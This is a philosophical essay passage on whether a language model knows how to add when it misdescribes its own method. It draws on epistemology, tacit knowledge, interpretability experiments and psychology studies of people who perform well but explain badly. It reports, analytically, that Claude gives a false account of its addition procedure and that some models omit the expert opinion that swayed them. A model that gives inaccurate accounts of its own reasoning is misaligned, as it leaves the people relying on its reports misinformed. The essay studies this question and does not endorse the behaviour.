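John Bengson and Marc Moffett offer a case that looks closer to Claude's. Irina, a novice skater, is trying to do a salchow, a jump that takes off from the back inside edge of one foot and lands on the back outside edge of the other. She wrongly believes that it takes off from a front outside edge and lands on a front inside edge. But a neurological abnormality makes her move differently from how she thinks she does, so she lands a perfect salchow every time she tries her mistaken version.

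Bengson and Moffett conclude that Irina can reliably do a salchow but doesn't know how to do one. On their view, someone who knows how to do a task must be acquainted with a way of doing it and have a correct and complete conception of that way. If Claude's only conception of its method is the one it stated, it doesn't meet the second requirement for the method it used. It may still meet both requirements for written column addition, which it describes correctly.

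In *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, Carter and Czarnecki argue that this case can be read in two ways, and that neither reading refutes the ability view.

If the abnormality produces the jumps, the ability isn't Irina's. Carter and Czarnecki compare her to Keith Lehrer's Truetemp, who doesn't know that he has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. The device is reliable, but it isn't integrated with the rest of his mind, so his success doesn't show an ability of his own.

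If instead Irina's false belief has no effect on her jumps, she is like Chopin*, an imaginary pianist who plays the *Minute Waltz* exactly as Chopin would but believes that one of its notes should be an A, not an E. He never thinks about this belief while playing. It would be strange to deny that he knows how to play the waltz and, on this reading, that Irina knows how to do a salchow.

Claude is more like Chopin* than like Truetemp. Nobody implanted an adding device in it, and the two paths it uses to add came from the same training as the rest of the network. As far as anyone can tell, it produced the false description after adding, and the description had no effect on the sum. Claude misdescribes the whole procedure, which is a bigger mistake than one wrong note, but the size of the mistake doesn't matter if the description played no part in the addition.

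One form of the integration requirement would count against Claude. Carter and Czarnecki cite Jonathan Kvanvig's idea that the trouble in cases like Truetemp's is that how a person forms beliefs doesn't cohere with how they understand the reliability of different ways of forming them. If this means that people must understand their own methods correctly, the requirement is too strict, because the ball players would fail it too. Carter and Czarnecki may not want to credit Claude with know-how, since they call it "honorific" to say that a computer knows how to cool itself down.

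Bengson and Moffett also describe Chris, who is good with her hands and can find and follow instructions online, but has never built a kytoon, a cross between a kite and a balloon. They say that even before she looks anything up, she is reliably able to build one when she decides to, but doesn't yet know how. A language model with web search is in Chris's position for many tasks. Testers who score only the finished product may therefore mistake instructions on a website for the model's own know-how.

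### Doing it on purpose

Susie doesn't know how to annoy Joe, and a natural explanation is that she can't annoy him intentionally. Intellectualists and their opponents mostly agree that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Piñeros Glasscock illustrates this connection with dice in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*. People often roll a six, but never intentionally, because they don't know how. A man who could see the die in slow motion and time his drop to get a six would know how, and could do it intentionally.

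Some intellectualists argue from intentional action. To do something intentionally, a person needs a plan, which includes a belief about how to do it. That belief must amount to knowledge, because someone who defuses a bomb by happening to cut the right wire doesn't defuse it intentionally. So anyone who acts intentionally has both know-how and knowledge of the means, and these intellectualists say this is because the know-how consists in that knowledge.

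Kieran Setiya thinks instead that the person defuses the bomb intentionally without knowing how. Piñeros Glasscock replies with a bomb that shuts off only if a fair die lands on six. Nobody who rolls a six defuses that bomb intentionally, and picking a wire at random is no different. Setiya has a better counterexample to the claim that intentional action requires belief. A man recovering from paralysis may not believe that he can clench his fist, but he can still try, and clench it intentionally. Pavese replies that the man must have at least some confidence that he will succeed, and that this degree of confidence may itself be knowledge.

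Even if the argument works, the knowledge it establishes can be very coarse. A player can intentionally catch a ball by running to where it will land, without knowing anything about his gaze. Likewise, if Claude adds intentionally, it may need to know only that it gets the total by combining the two numbers, in which case its false story about carrying wouldn't matter.

Whether Claude does anything intentionally is harder to settle. Piñeros Glasscock borrows an example from Gareth Evans, in which a man at a radio station says he wants to make a complaint and someone replies, "Then you want to see Mr X of our legal department." The reply is true in one sense, because it helps explain what the man is doing. But he has never heard of Mr X, so he doesn't represent that desire to himself. "Claude is trying to add the numbers" is clearly true in the first sense, because it helps people interpret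 Claude. Piñeros Glasscock thinks the second sense is the one that matters for know-how, and whether the claim is true in that sense depends on whether Claude represents the task and whether this representation guides what it does.

In an example from Pavese, Miriam, who has been blind from birth, learns the rules of chess as pure algebra without ever hearing of chess. When she gains her sight and sees a chessboard, she finds two ways to match her rules to the pieces, one of which swaps the roles of the king and the queen. Until she learns which one is chess, she can't play chess intentionally, however well she understands the rules. A model that produced correct digits without connecting them to the user's question would be like Miriam. Claude probably isn't like that, since it applies the result to the question and can explain what a sum is.

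### Denying practical knowledge to AI

*From task structures to world models* (2023), one of the more favorable accounts of language models, credits them with "instrumental knowledge" and examines how far this can include the "worldly" knowledge that people get from their models of the world. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart accepts that current AI has abilities but not skills. For Stuart, a skill is a learned ability for a particular task, shown in intentional actions that the agent can control, so reliable success alone is not enough. Someone who has such skills and deserves credit for developing them has what Stuart calls pragmatic understanding.

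Stuart thinks that deserving credit takes awareness of what one is doing and control over it, and that AI has neither. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, isn't aware of what a protein is. Stuart argues that algorithms are rules and that rules aren't agents. He admits that this is controversial and says he is following the majority of philosophers of AI rather than proving the point.

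The argument from rules isn't convincing, because something that follows a recipe may be able to cook even though the recipe itself can't. The system that adds is a running network, and whether it has control depends on what it does as it runs. Pavese says in *The Epistemology of Skills* that people show control by adjusting an action as it unfolds. A coding agent does at least something similar when it runs its program, reads the error message and repairs the code. Claude has much less opportunity to adjust when it produces 95 in a single forward pass.

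Pavese gives Stuart a better argument. She says that people become experts by practising with the intention of fixing mistakes, whereas rote repetition and reinforcement are enough to form a habit. During training, an algorithm changes the weights, and the model doesn't have to intend any improvement. By this standard, Claude's addition may be a very good habit rather than a skill. But Claude could still know how to add, since Stuart accepts that a person can know how to swim after a few lessons without being skilled at it. The argument counts against Claude's knowing how to add only if know-how requires intentional action.

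Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, takes the bolder view that AI will always fail at some tasks. He defines practical knowledge as expertise that people show in action and that explicit rules don't capture. English speakers, for instance, pronounce the "th" in "this" and "thing" differently, though few know that they do. Smith argues that many tasks require predicting complex systems, such as families, stock markets and conversations, and that no data can represent how such systems will behave in future. He lists driving in unfamiliar places, settling disputes, reading medical scans and anything creative among the tasks at which AI had failed to achieve "any sort of success" when he wrote.

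The claim about creativity has turned out to be false. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new every year, and solving them takes ingenuity. Smith also said that the tacit side of science would be beyond AI models, and gave the pure mathematician's fascination with abstract structures as a clear example. Models can evidently find proofs whether or not they feel that fascination.

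The record on driving is more mixed. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities. But Smith took the driving task from a list by Gary Marcus, which specifies unfamiliar places and unusual circumstances, and driverless cars have had trouble with unusual situations. This is a real weakness, but it is far from a complete lack of success.

Language also poses a problem for Smith's argument. He grants that AI can already produce and interpret it, but he counts every conversation as a complex system that no such model can capture. If practical knowledge is expertise shown in performance, each new success makes it harder to deny that AI has some. An inability to state the rules can't be his reason for denying it, because he says English speakers know how to say "this" and "thing" without knowing the rule.

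### The verdicts compared

For Claude's answer of 95, the accounts compare as follows.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on Claude | Fact about models that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism with a practical mode of presentation | Knowing that some way is a way for oneself to do the task, and thinking of it practically | Open: the two paths look practical, but nobody has shown that Claude knows they are a way to add | Internal evidence that Claude represents the method as a way to add and relies on this |
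| Intellectualism with Stalnaker's account of belief | The same, but dispositions are enough for belief | Knows how, if something in Claude plays the part of a desire | No stable goal behind its answers |
| Simple ability view | Reliable success | Knows how | Failure on sums unlike those in training |
| Integrated ability | Reliable success that comes from the system's own connected capacities | Probably knows how, if a model can have such capacities at all | An adding mechanism that works in isolation from the rest of the network |
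| Bengson and Moffett | Acquaintance with a way, and a correct and complete conception of it | Doesn't know how by the method it used, but may by written columns | A correct conception of the two paths, whether or not Claude states it |
| Craig and Habgood-Coote | Being able to teach the task, or to answer the question of how to do it | Knows how | Explanations that mislead learners |
| Ability to act intentionally | Being able to do the task on purpose | Open | A representation of the task that guides and corrects the answer, or proof that there is none |
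| Stuart on pragmatic understanding | Learned, controlled skills for which the agent deserves credit | Lacks it, though this alone doesn't rule out knowledge-how | Awareness of what it is doing and control over it |
| Smith on practical knowledge | Expertise shown in action that explicit rules don't capture | No clear verdict on sums; denies it for creative and other open-ended work | Success at such work, which AI has already had in mathematics |

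## Tacit knowledge as a middle category

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described a kind of knowledge that might fit whatever Claude uses to work out that 36 + 59 = 95. He was writing about connectionist networks, the predecessors of today's language models. He wanted a notion that requires more than behaving in accordance with a rule but doesn't require a copy of the rule inside the system.

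### Three grades of knowing a rule

The weakest grade in Davies's scheme is mere conformity to a rule, which requires only that a system's outputs match those the rule would give. Budding, who applies the scheme to language models, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network may conform both to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats, and it's unclear which, if either, it uses.

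Explicit representation is the strongest grade. The expert system Cyc, for example, stores statements that people wrote for it. If a system like this answers "Paris" because it retrieved the statement "Paris is the capital of France", it knows that fact explicitly.

Tacit knowledge falls between knowledge-how and knowledge-that. A system tacitly knows a rule when some internal structure corresponds to the rule and guides the system's behaviour, though nothing in the system states the rule. Noam Chomsky explained people's speech by their tacit knowledge of grammar, and W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows when many sets of rules fit everything she says. Davies helps answer this question by holding that she tacitly knows the rules that match the causes of her behaviour.

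Davies sets three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences about Paris do.
- Causal systematicity: when several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism in the system accounts for all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs in such a pattern share a property inside the system, and this property brings the mechanism into play. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

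Suppose two systems complete the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in". Both answer "Paris" every time. The first system has memorised three separate links, each from one sentence to "Paris". In the second, all three sentences activate a single component, which produces "Paris". Only the second system is causally systematic. An experimenter can tell the two apart by altering their internal workings. Changing the shared component so that it produces "Rome" changes all three answers, whereas changing one memorised link changes only one.

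The same test applies to addition. If one component of Claude's last-digit path produces the 5 in 36 plus 59, 16 plus 49 and 86 plus 29, it is a common cause of these answers, and Claude is a good candidate for tacitly knowing that 6 and 9 give a final 5. This would not be tacit knowledge of the school method, which needs a mechanism for carrying, so Claude could tacitly know the last-digit rule while stating a different one.

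Causal systematicity doesn't sharply distinguish rules from memorised tables, though. A system that had memorised only the sums of the hundred pairs of final digits would still use the same component whenever it added numbers ending in 6 and 9, so it would be systematic about final digits but not about addition as a whole.

### Davies's doubt and Budding's reply

Davies himself denied that complex networks have tacit knowledge, because he thought they lack syntactic structure. In a symbolic program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. A network represents coffee by a pattern of activity across many units that differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism, so the network isn't causally systematic.

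Budding replies that Davies asks for too much. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Budding thinks it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have similar vectors, since the network can then detect the similarity and process them in similar ways.

Davies's coffee example has less force against language models than Budding allows. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a model first assigns each token a vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. "Coffee" therefore starts with the same vector in both phrases, apart from information about its position, and the differences arise only in later layers. But this reply works only when the inputs share a word. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark built for the 1889 World's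 Fair", for example, refer to the same thing but have almost no words in common.

Closeness also doesn't guarantee shared processing, because a network can learn to treat two nearby points differently. Budding admits it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical pathways. Her case therefore depends mostly on experiments in which researchers interfere with a model and see which answers change.

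### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main example is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a factual sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the correct answer. The middle layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, were important.

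Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs store facts as key-value pairs. The key responds to a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value supplies what the model has learned about it. They calculated a new pair that linked the tower to Rome and wrote it into one MLP, where it took effect at the last token of the tower's name. The edited model then put the tower in Rome even when they reworded the prompt, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what Davies's account predicts if the edit changed a common cause. However, Budding notes that some edits failed to carry over to rewordings or affected unrelated answers.

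Later work weakened the claim about where the fact is stored. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places the tracing had picked out. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited place.

Hase's finding doesn't refute Budding, because tacit knowledge in Davies's sense doesn't need a single location. Budding suggests that a common cause may span several layers, and Beckmann and Queloz report that the attention mechanism also helps to recall facts. But Hase's finding weakens Budding's evidence, because an edit might create a new common cause instead of changing an existing one. And since the edit acts on the tower's name, its success with reworded prompts may show only that the prompts all contain that name.

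Beckmann and Queloz describe better evidence of a common cause for differently worded inputs. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is its name, a phrase like "the colored bridge in SF", text in another language or a picture. When they forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This is close to what Davies wanted, because the same pattern responds to many descriptions of the bridge and affects what the model says, but it shows something more like a concept than knowledge of a fact or a rule.

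### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Even if models meet Davies's conditions, it may be wrong to call the result knowledge. Philosophers often take knowledge to be justified true belief, and states of tacit knowledge may not be beliefs. People are often unaware of these states and use them only for particular jobs, such as forming sentences, whereas a belief can be put to many uses. A person also needs some concept of France and of a capital to know that Paris is the capital of France, but can form sentences by a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state the rule.

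Budding sets this question aside. She keeps the word "knowledge" because Davies and many AI researchers use it, and she claims only that tacit knowledge can help explain what a model does. That is reasonable for her purposes, but her argument therefore can't show that a model knows its method is a way to add, which intellectualists require for knowing how to add.

The worry about concepts is easier to answer for some facts than for methods. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the Golden Gate Bridge pattern does much of what a human concept does. The pattern can even be wrong if, as one view holds, training gives it the function of representing the bridge, since responding to something else is then a mistake. By contrast, Claude presumably has the concept of a last digit, because it can talk about last digits, but nothing shows that its last-digit path uses that concept.

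### Polanyi's pianist and Collins's sapphire

An outsider might find and write down tacit knowledge of Davies's kind. Budding points out that a rule researchers can describe after enough work is tacit only in the sense that it was hard to find. In a stricter sense, knowledge is tacit only if nobody could describe the structure behind it, even in principle.

Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, was more interested in the person who has it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reviews his examples. People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how, so "we can know more than we can tell". A person hammering a nail relies on the feeling in her palm while attending to the nail. A pianist falters if he turns his attention to his fingers.

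Polanyi also held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because people need tacit knowledge to understand and apply even an explicit statement. This is close to Ryle's point about the chess pupil. Tacit knowledge therefore isn't a middle category for Polanyi, since explicit knowledge depends on it.

Polanyi's slogan that "we can know more than we can tell" seems to fit Claude, which can do things it doesn't describe correctly. But his account depends on a distinction between what a person attends to and what she merely relies on, which has no obvious counterpart in a forward pass. The attention mechanism is not attention in Polanyi's sense, despite the shared name.

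Polanyi thought that discovery needs tacit knowledge too, because a scientist must sense which problems are promising before she can say why. Herbert Simon replied that solving a problem requires only a way to generate candidates and a test for recognising a solution, with the search guided by rules of thumb that people can state. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, partly supports Simon, because it proposes proofs and a proof checker tests them. But as Chuma and colleagues observe, AlphaProof guides its search with learned judgements that nobody can state, which is a point in Polanyi's favour.

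The sociologist Harry Collins moved the discussion from what one person can say to what people can pass on. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but haven't put, or can't put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. His example is the quality factor of sapphire, which measures how slowly a vibrating crystal stops ringing. A Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million, and for about 20 years nobody in the West could reproduce them. Scientists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then worked in their laboratory, but they still couldn't get a high reading. They succeeded in June 1999, after he returned for another week.

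Such visits pass on some knowledge that nobody realises they have. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early type of laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had learned from a group with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. People did not generally understand until later that the length of the wire mattered.

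Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and it can become explicit. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. Collins thinks collective tacit knowledge is the real obstacle for machines. By his standards, finding a clear mechanism inside a model wouldn't show that the model has this knowledge, because it might still lack the judgement that comes from belonging to a community.

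### The paper the physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne illustrate collective tacit knowledge with a paper that Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper, by a physics professor, attacked the standard detectors, in which laser light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it.

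Collins listed eight reasons for this, seven from the physicists' answers and one from his own knowledge of how science works. For example, the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and the author had few scientific achievements. The journal and paper mostly cited a small circle of people, the style was slightly off, and attacks on relativity had passed their "sell-by date". Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking with other experts in small groups, and that language models have no access to these conversations.

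Some of these reasons don't seem very tacit. "I have never heard of this journal" is an ordinary statement, and the physicists gave it when Collins asked. It's harder to state how much each reason should count, since an unknown author might be a crank or, as one physicist acknowledged, an unknown Einstein.

Collins and Thorne asked a panel of language models whether vaccines cause autism, but never showed any model the fringe paper. (They report 18 models in the text but list 19 in their table.) All of the models answered no. Scientists had already settled this question in writing, so the test was easy and can't show how models would judge a new fringe paper.

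Their other test was a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat. The contestant does better to switch, because the remaining box has a two-thirds chance of containing the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tested recommended switching. Collins and Thorne counted ten of the 14 people who replied, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which would make it better not to switch.

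The difference is striking, but the comparison has problems. Collins and Thorne excluded two people who gave an answer without an explanation and two who disputed the original solution. They also explained the original puzzle to the people first, which may have encouraged them to look for a twist. At most, the test shows that models from early 2025 tended to give a familiar answer when a change in the story should have made them reconsider. It doesn't show that they lacked the physicists' collective knowledge. A better test would give current models a mix of unfamiliar fringe papers and serious ones, and compare their choices with those of specialists.

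Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more solutions, and that models fail on new kinds of questions. Their article contains some evidence against this. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the usual Monty Hall answer even when the doors were made of glass. It later got this version right, perhaps because people had discussed it online. But Collins invented a new version in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

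Mathematics is a bigger problem for the claim. In July 2026, mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three that someone had found with Anthropic's Fable model. No written discussion contained that answer. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to fields with settled rules, and the counterexample can be checked with a short calculation. Physicists have no such calculation for deciding which papers are worth reading, so Collins and Thorne may still be right about that kind of judgement.

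### Instrumental knowledge and grades of understanding

Other middle categories do not involve the community. *From task structures to world models* defines instrumental knowledge by a system's ability to perform tasks across relevant domains. A model may acquire it by inferring the task from the text, such as translating or summarising, and choosing its next words accordingly. A model could learn to translate with little knowledge of the world, for example, by learning how phrases in two languages correspond without modelling the things they describe.

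GPT-4's answers to two versions of one question show how limited such knowledge can be. Asked ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. Asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is an old model, but Davies's conditions should catch this sort of failure, because the questions mean nearly the same thing and whatever produced the right answer to one did not reliably produce it for the other.

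Instrumental knowledge depends on what a system can do, so the memorising system and the system with a shared component would qualify for it equally if they performed equally well. Instrumental knowledge is therefore closer to skill than to Davies's tacit knowledge. The term is useful for describing what models can do, but it can't settle whether their skill is knowledge in any further sense.

Beckmann and Queloz look inside the model instead, and they write about understanding, which they take to be a matter of grasping connections. They distinguish three grades:

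- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact circuit that computes them, so the model no longer needs to memorise each one.

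Their example of principled understanding is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, and later developed a circuit that also worked on new sums. It scored 100 percent on the training sums both before and after the change, so on those sums its two stages behaved identically, like Davies's two systems.

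Calling the later stage "principled understanding" may go too far. The circuit computes sums according to a principle, but that doesn't mean the network grasps the principle, any more than Ryle's clock grasps how to keep time. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the circuit unifies many facts and applies to new cases, as philosophers expect understanding to do. That is a good reason to rank it above memorisation, but a weaker reason to think that the network knows why its method works.

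Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model can use both sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, keeps an internal record of which squares each player holds. When researchers altered this record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. But near the end of a game it seemed to rely on the record less, perhaps because shortcuts work when few squares are left. Its moves may therefore draw on tacit knowledge of the board for most of a game and on shortcuts in the last few turns.

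## Experiments on people who perform well and explain badly

Davies's test for tacit knowledge requires looking inside a system. Psychologists usually couldn't do that with people, so they compared what people did with what they said about it. The two often didn't match, as with the ball players who misdescribed their own gaze. The most famous example comes from a man with amnesia.

### A patient who learned without remembering

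In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. His seizures became much rarer, but from then on he forgot almost everything soon after it happened. He remained intelligent, with an IQ of 118 in 1962.

The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Atlantic OER's *Introduction to Memory* reports that he improved significantly over 30 trials in three days, though he was not aware of having done the task before. Other researchers later repeated the task with him, and he kept the skill when they retested him after gaps of a week, 15 days and nearly a year, according to Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*.

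H.M. couldn't learn every task this way. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, describe a maze with 28 choice points that comparable people master in fewer than 25 trials. H.M. made no progress in 215. Mirror drawing requires learning a new way of moving, whereas the maze requires remembering a list of turns, the sort of thing he couldn't retain.

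H.M. also took a card-sorting test, which is closer to Claude's case than mirror drawing is. He had to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work out from the examiner's responses when the rule had changed. In 1962 he completed all six stages without difficulty. Afterwards he assumed that he had used the same principle throughout, though he had kept changing it. Presumably he had forgotten the changes. Forgetting is a less obvious explanation of Claude's mistake, because some of what the network computed while adding is still available when Claude describes its method.

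### The argument from cognitive science

H.M. helped persuade cognitive scientists that declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for motor skills) are separate systems. Some philosophers use this distinction against intellectualism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
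2. The procedural system alone stores motor knowledge-how.
3. The declarative system alone stores propositional knowledge.

*On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) uses cases of amnesia to argue that some knowledge-how requires no propositional knowledge, contrary to Stanley and Williamson's view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

The second premise has drawn the most criticism. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the task, and Pavese has made the same objection. Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave other amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use they could learn only by being told. The patients got better at handling the tools over several days, but only because someone explained the tools again each day. A tennis player who needed constant reminders of what a racket is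 wouldn't count as skilled, and Stanley and Krakauer think H.M. wasn't skilled at mirror drawing either. They think he had only improved his "motor acuity", meaning his movements had become smoother and more precise, and they compare this to getting better at telling how a line is tilted.

They also reject the third premise if declarative knowledge has to be something a person can state, and Stanley's punch-drunk boxer is one of their examples.

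The reply shows that H.M. needed some knowledge of facts to draw the star. But someone who has to be told what the task is may still have some knowledge of how to do it. A pianist who forgets which piece she is supposed to play needs a reminder, but the reminder doesn't teach her the fingering. H.M. also had instructions on the first day, so the instructions alone can't explain why he drew better on the third.

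Stanley and Krakauer accept that skill involves more than knowledge of facts. Opponents of intellectualism can therefore weaken the second premise to say that declarative knowledge is never the whole of knowledge-how. Intellectualists have replies to this too. Yuri Cath suggests that the procedural part is a precondition for knowledge-how rather than part of it. Pavese counts it as a practical representation, which her intellectualism already requires.

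Newer experiments complicate the textbook account of H.M. In one modern version of the mirror task, people say where they intend to aim before each movement. From these reports, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, attribute over 90 percent of the learning to explicit strategies. They suggest that H.M. may have used such strategies within each session and then forgotten them. But a forgotten strategy can't explain why he started the next session better than he had started the last. Automatic adjustment doesn't easily explain his success either. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* cites evidence that it hinders people in mirror tasks for the first few days.

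McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, tested a patient called L.S.J., who had lost nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides. At first she kept forgetting that the goal of the motor tasks was to land a small circle on a larger one. She had been a keen amateur pilot, so the researchers turned the circles into an aeroplane and a runway, and she stopped forgetting the goal.

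Over three days of mirror-reversed reaching, L.S.J. reduced her error by about 23 degrees, compared with an average of 27 for ten people of similar age. This broadly replicates the result with H.M. But when the researchers removed the reversal, she kept compensating for it, while the others easily went back to reaching normally. She also completely failed to learn a task in which keys moved a helicopter in arbitrary directions. McDougle and colleagues conclude that some motor learning doesn't need the damaged region, but that choosing and recalling strategies does.

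So both sides are partly right. H.M. got better at drawing because of something he couldn't recall, but he needed more than that.

### Running an imaginary sugar factory

People with healthy memories can also learn to do something without learning to explain it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simple computer simulations and then answer written questions about them. In the best-known simulation, the player runs a sugar factory and tries to hold its output at a target by choosing how many workers to employ. The computer uses a rule that the player never sees:

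*new output = 2 × workers − previous output*

Here output is in thousands of tons and workers are in hundreds, and the computer adds a small random error. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just made 5,000. The right choice is 700 workers, because twice 7 minus 5 is 9. If the factory then makes 9,000 tons, the player needs 900 workers to keep it there. The rule is hard to spot because the same workforce can give very different results.

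Practice made people significantly better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Across the experiments, people who controlled the simulations better tended to answer worse.

That last result could be explained by what the players saw, so it is weaker evidence for two separate ways of learning than it looks. Good players get the factory to its target and keep it there, so they see little of how it behaves in other states, while bad players see it in many states and can answer more questions about them. Two later experiments confirmed that better players had seen fewer of the possible changes in output.

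A questionnaire may also miss knowledge that people can put into words. In 1989, William Stanley and colleagues had players write advice for a novice, and the advice helped the novices who received it. But the players' own performance had improved well before their advice did. Dienes and Berry (1997) still conclude from such work that people can learn to control a complex system without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions.

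This is a better comparison for Claude than H.M. is. If Anthropic is right that Claude learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, then it had something like both the practice and the instruction, and neither had to affect the other.

### Giving reasons for a choice

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review collected cases in which people gave reasons for their behaviour that were not its causes. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they got 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had affected their choice.

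Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about a situation often gave the same reasons as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people usually explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what causes such behaviour. If the theory is right, the explanation is too, but the person did not reach it by observing the cause. Eftekharizadeh's models, which rarely mentioned the expert's opinion that had swayed them, may produce their explanations in a similar way.

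Critics objected that the experimenters had asked about the wrong cause. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that a person who sees only one version of an experiment can't know what they would have done in another. Ben Newell and David Shanks later argued that position probably mattered only indirectly. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the last pair they saw, provided it seemed at least as good as the others. In that case, a shopper who said she chose the pair because it seemed best was giving a true but incomplete reason. This criticism of the stockings study is fair, but it doesn't explain why outsiders so often guessed the same reasons.

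In an experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once on only 13 percent of these trials, or about a quarter if we include trials where they later said they had been suspicious. On the other trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

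The effect occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. In a 2012 experiment, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69 percent accepted at least one of two reversed answers. But Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that the effect depends heavily on how people are questioned. When an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had made their choice, they noticed the swap 80 percent of the time.

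Choice blindness experiments show how easily people invent reasons, but not that the reasons people give for their real choices are usually false, because a participant who is handed the photograph they didn't choose has no true reason to give for choosing it.

People who do something well can know how to do it even if they explain it badly. Nisbett and Wilson's work is evidence about explanations, not knowledge-how, because choosing stockings takes little skill. But the practised players did learn how to run the sugar factory, and it would be strange to deny that because of their questionnaire answers. If a false or missing self-description doesn't rule out knowledge-how in people, it can't by itself rule it out in Claude. However, the comparison doesn't show that Claude meets the other requirements for knowledge-how, which we credit people with meeting on other grounds.

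### Facts and skills in one set of weights

Like the amnesic patient H.M., a language model has skills from training it can't remember, and it needs a prompt each time it uses them. But H.M. couldn't retain new facts, whereas Claude learned both to add and to state the addition method taught in school, and training stored both abilities in the same weights.

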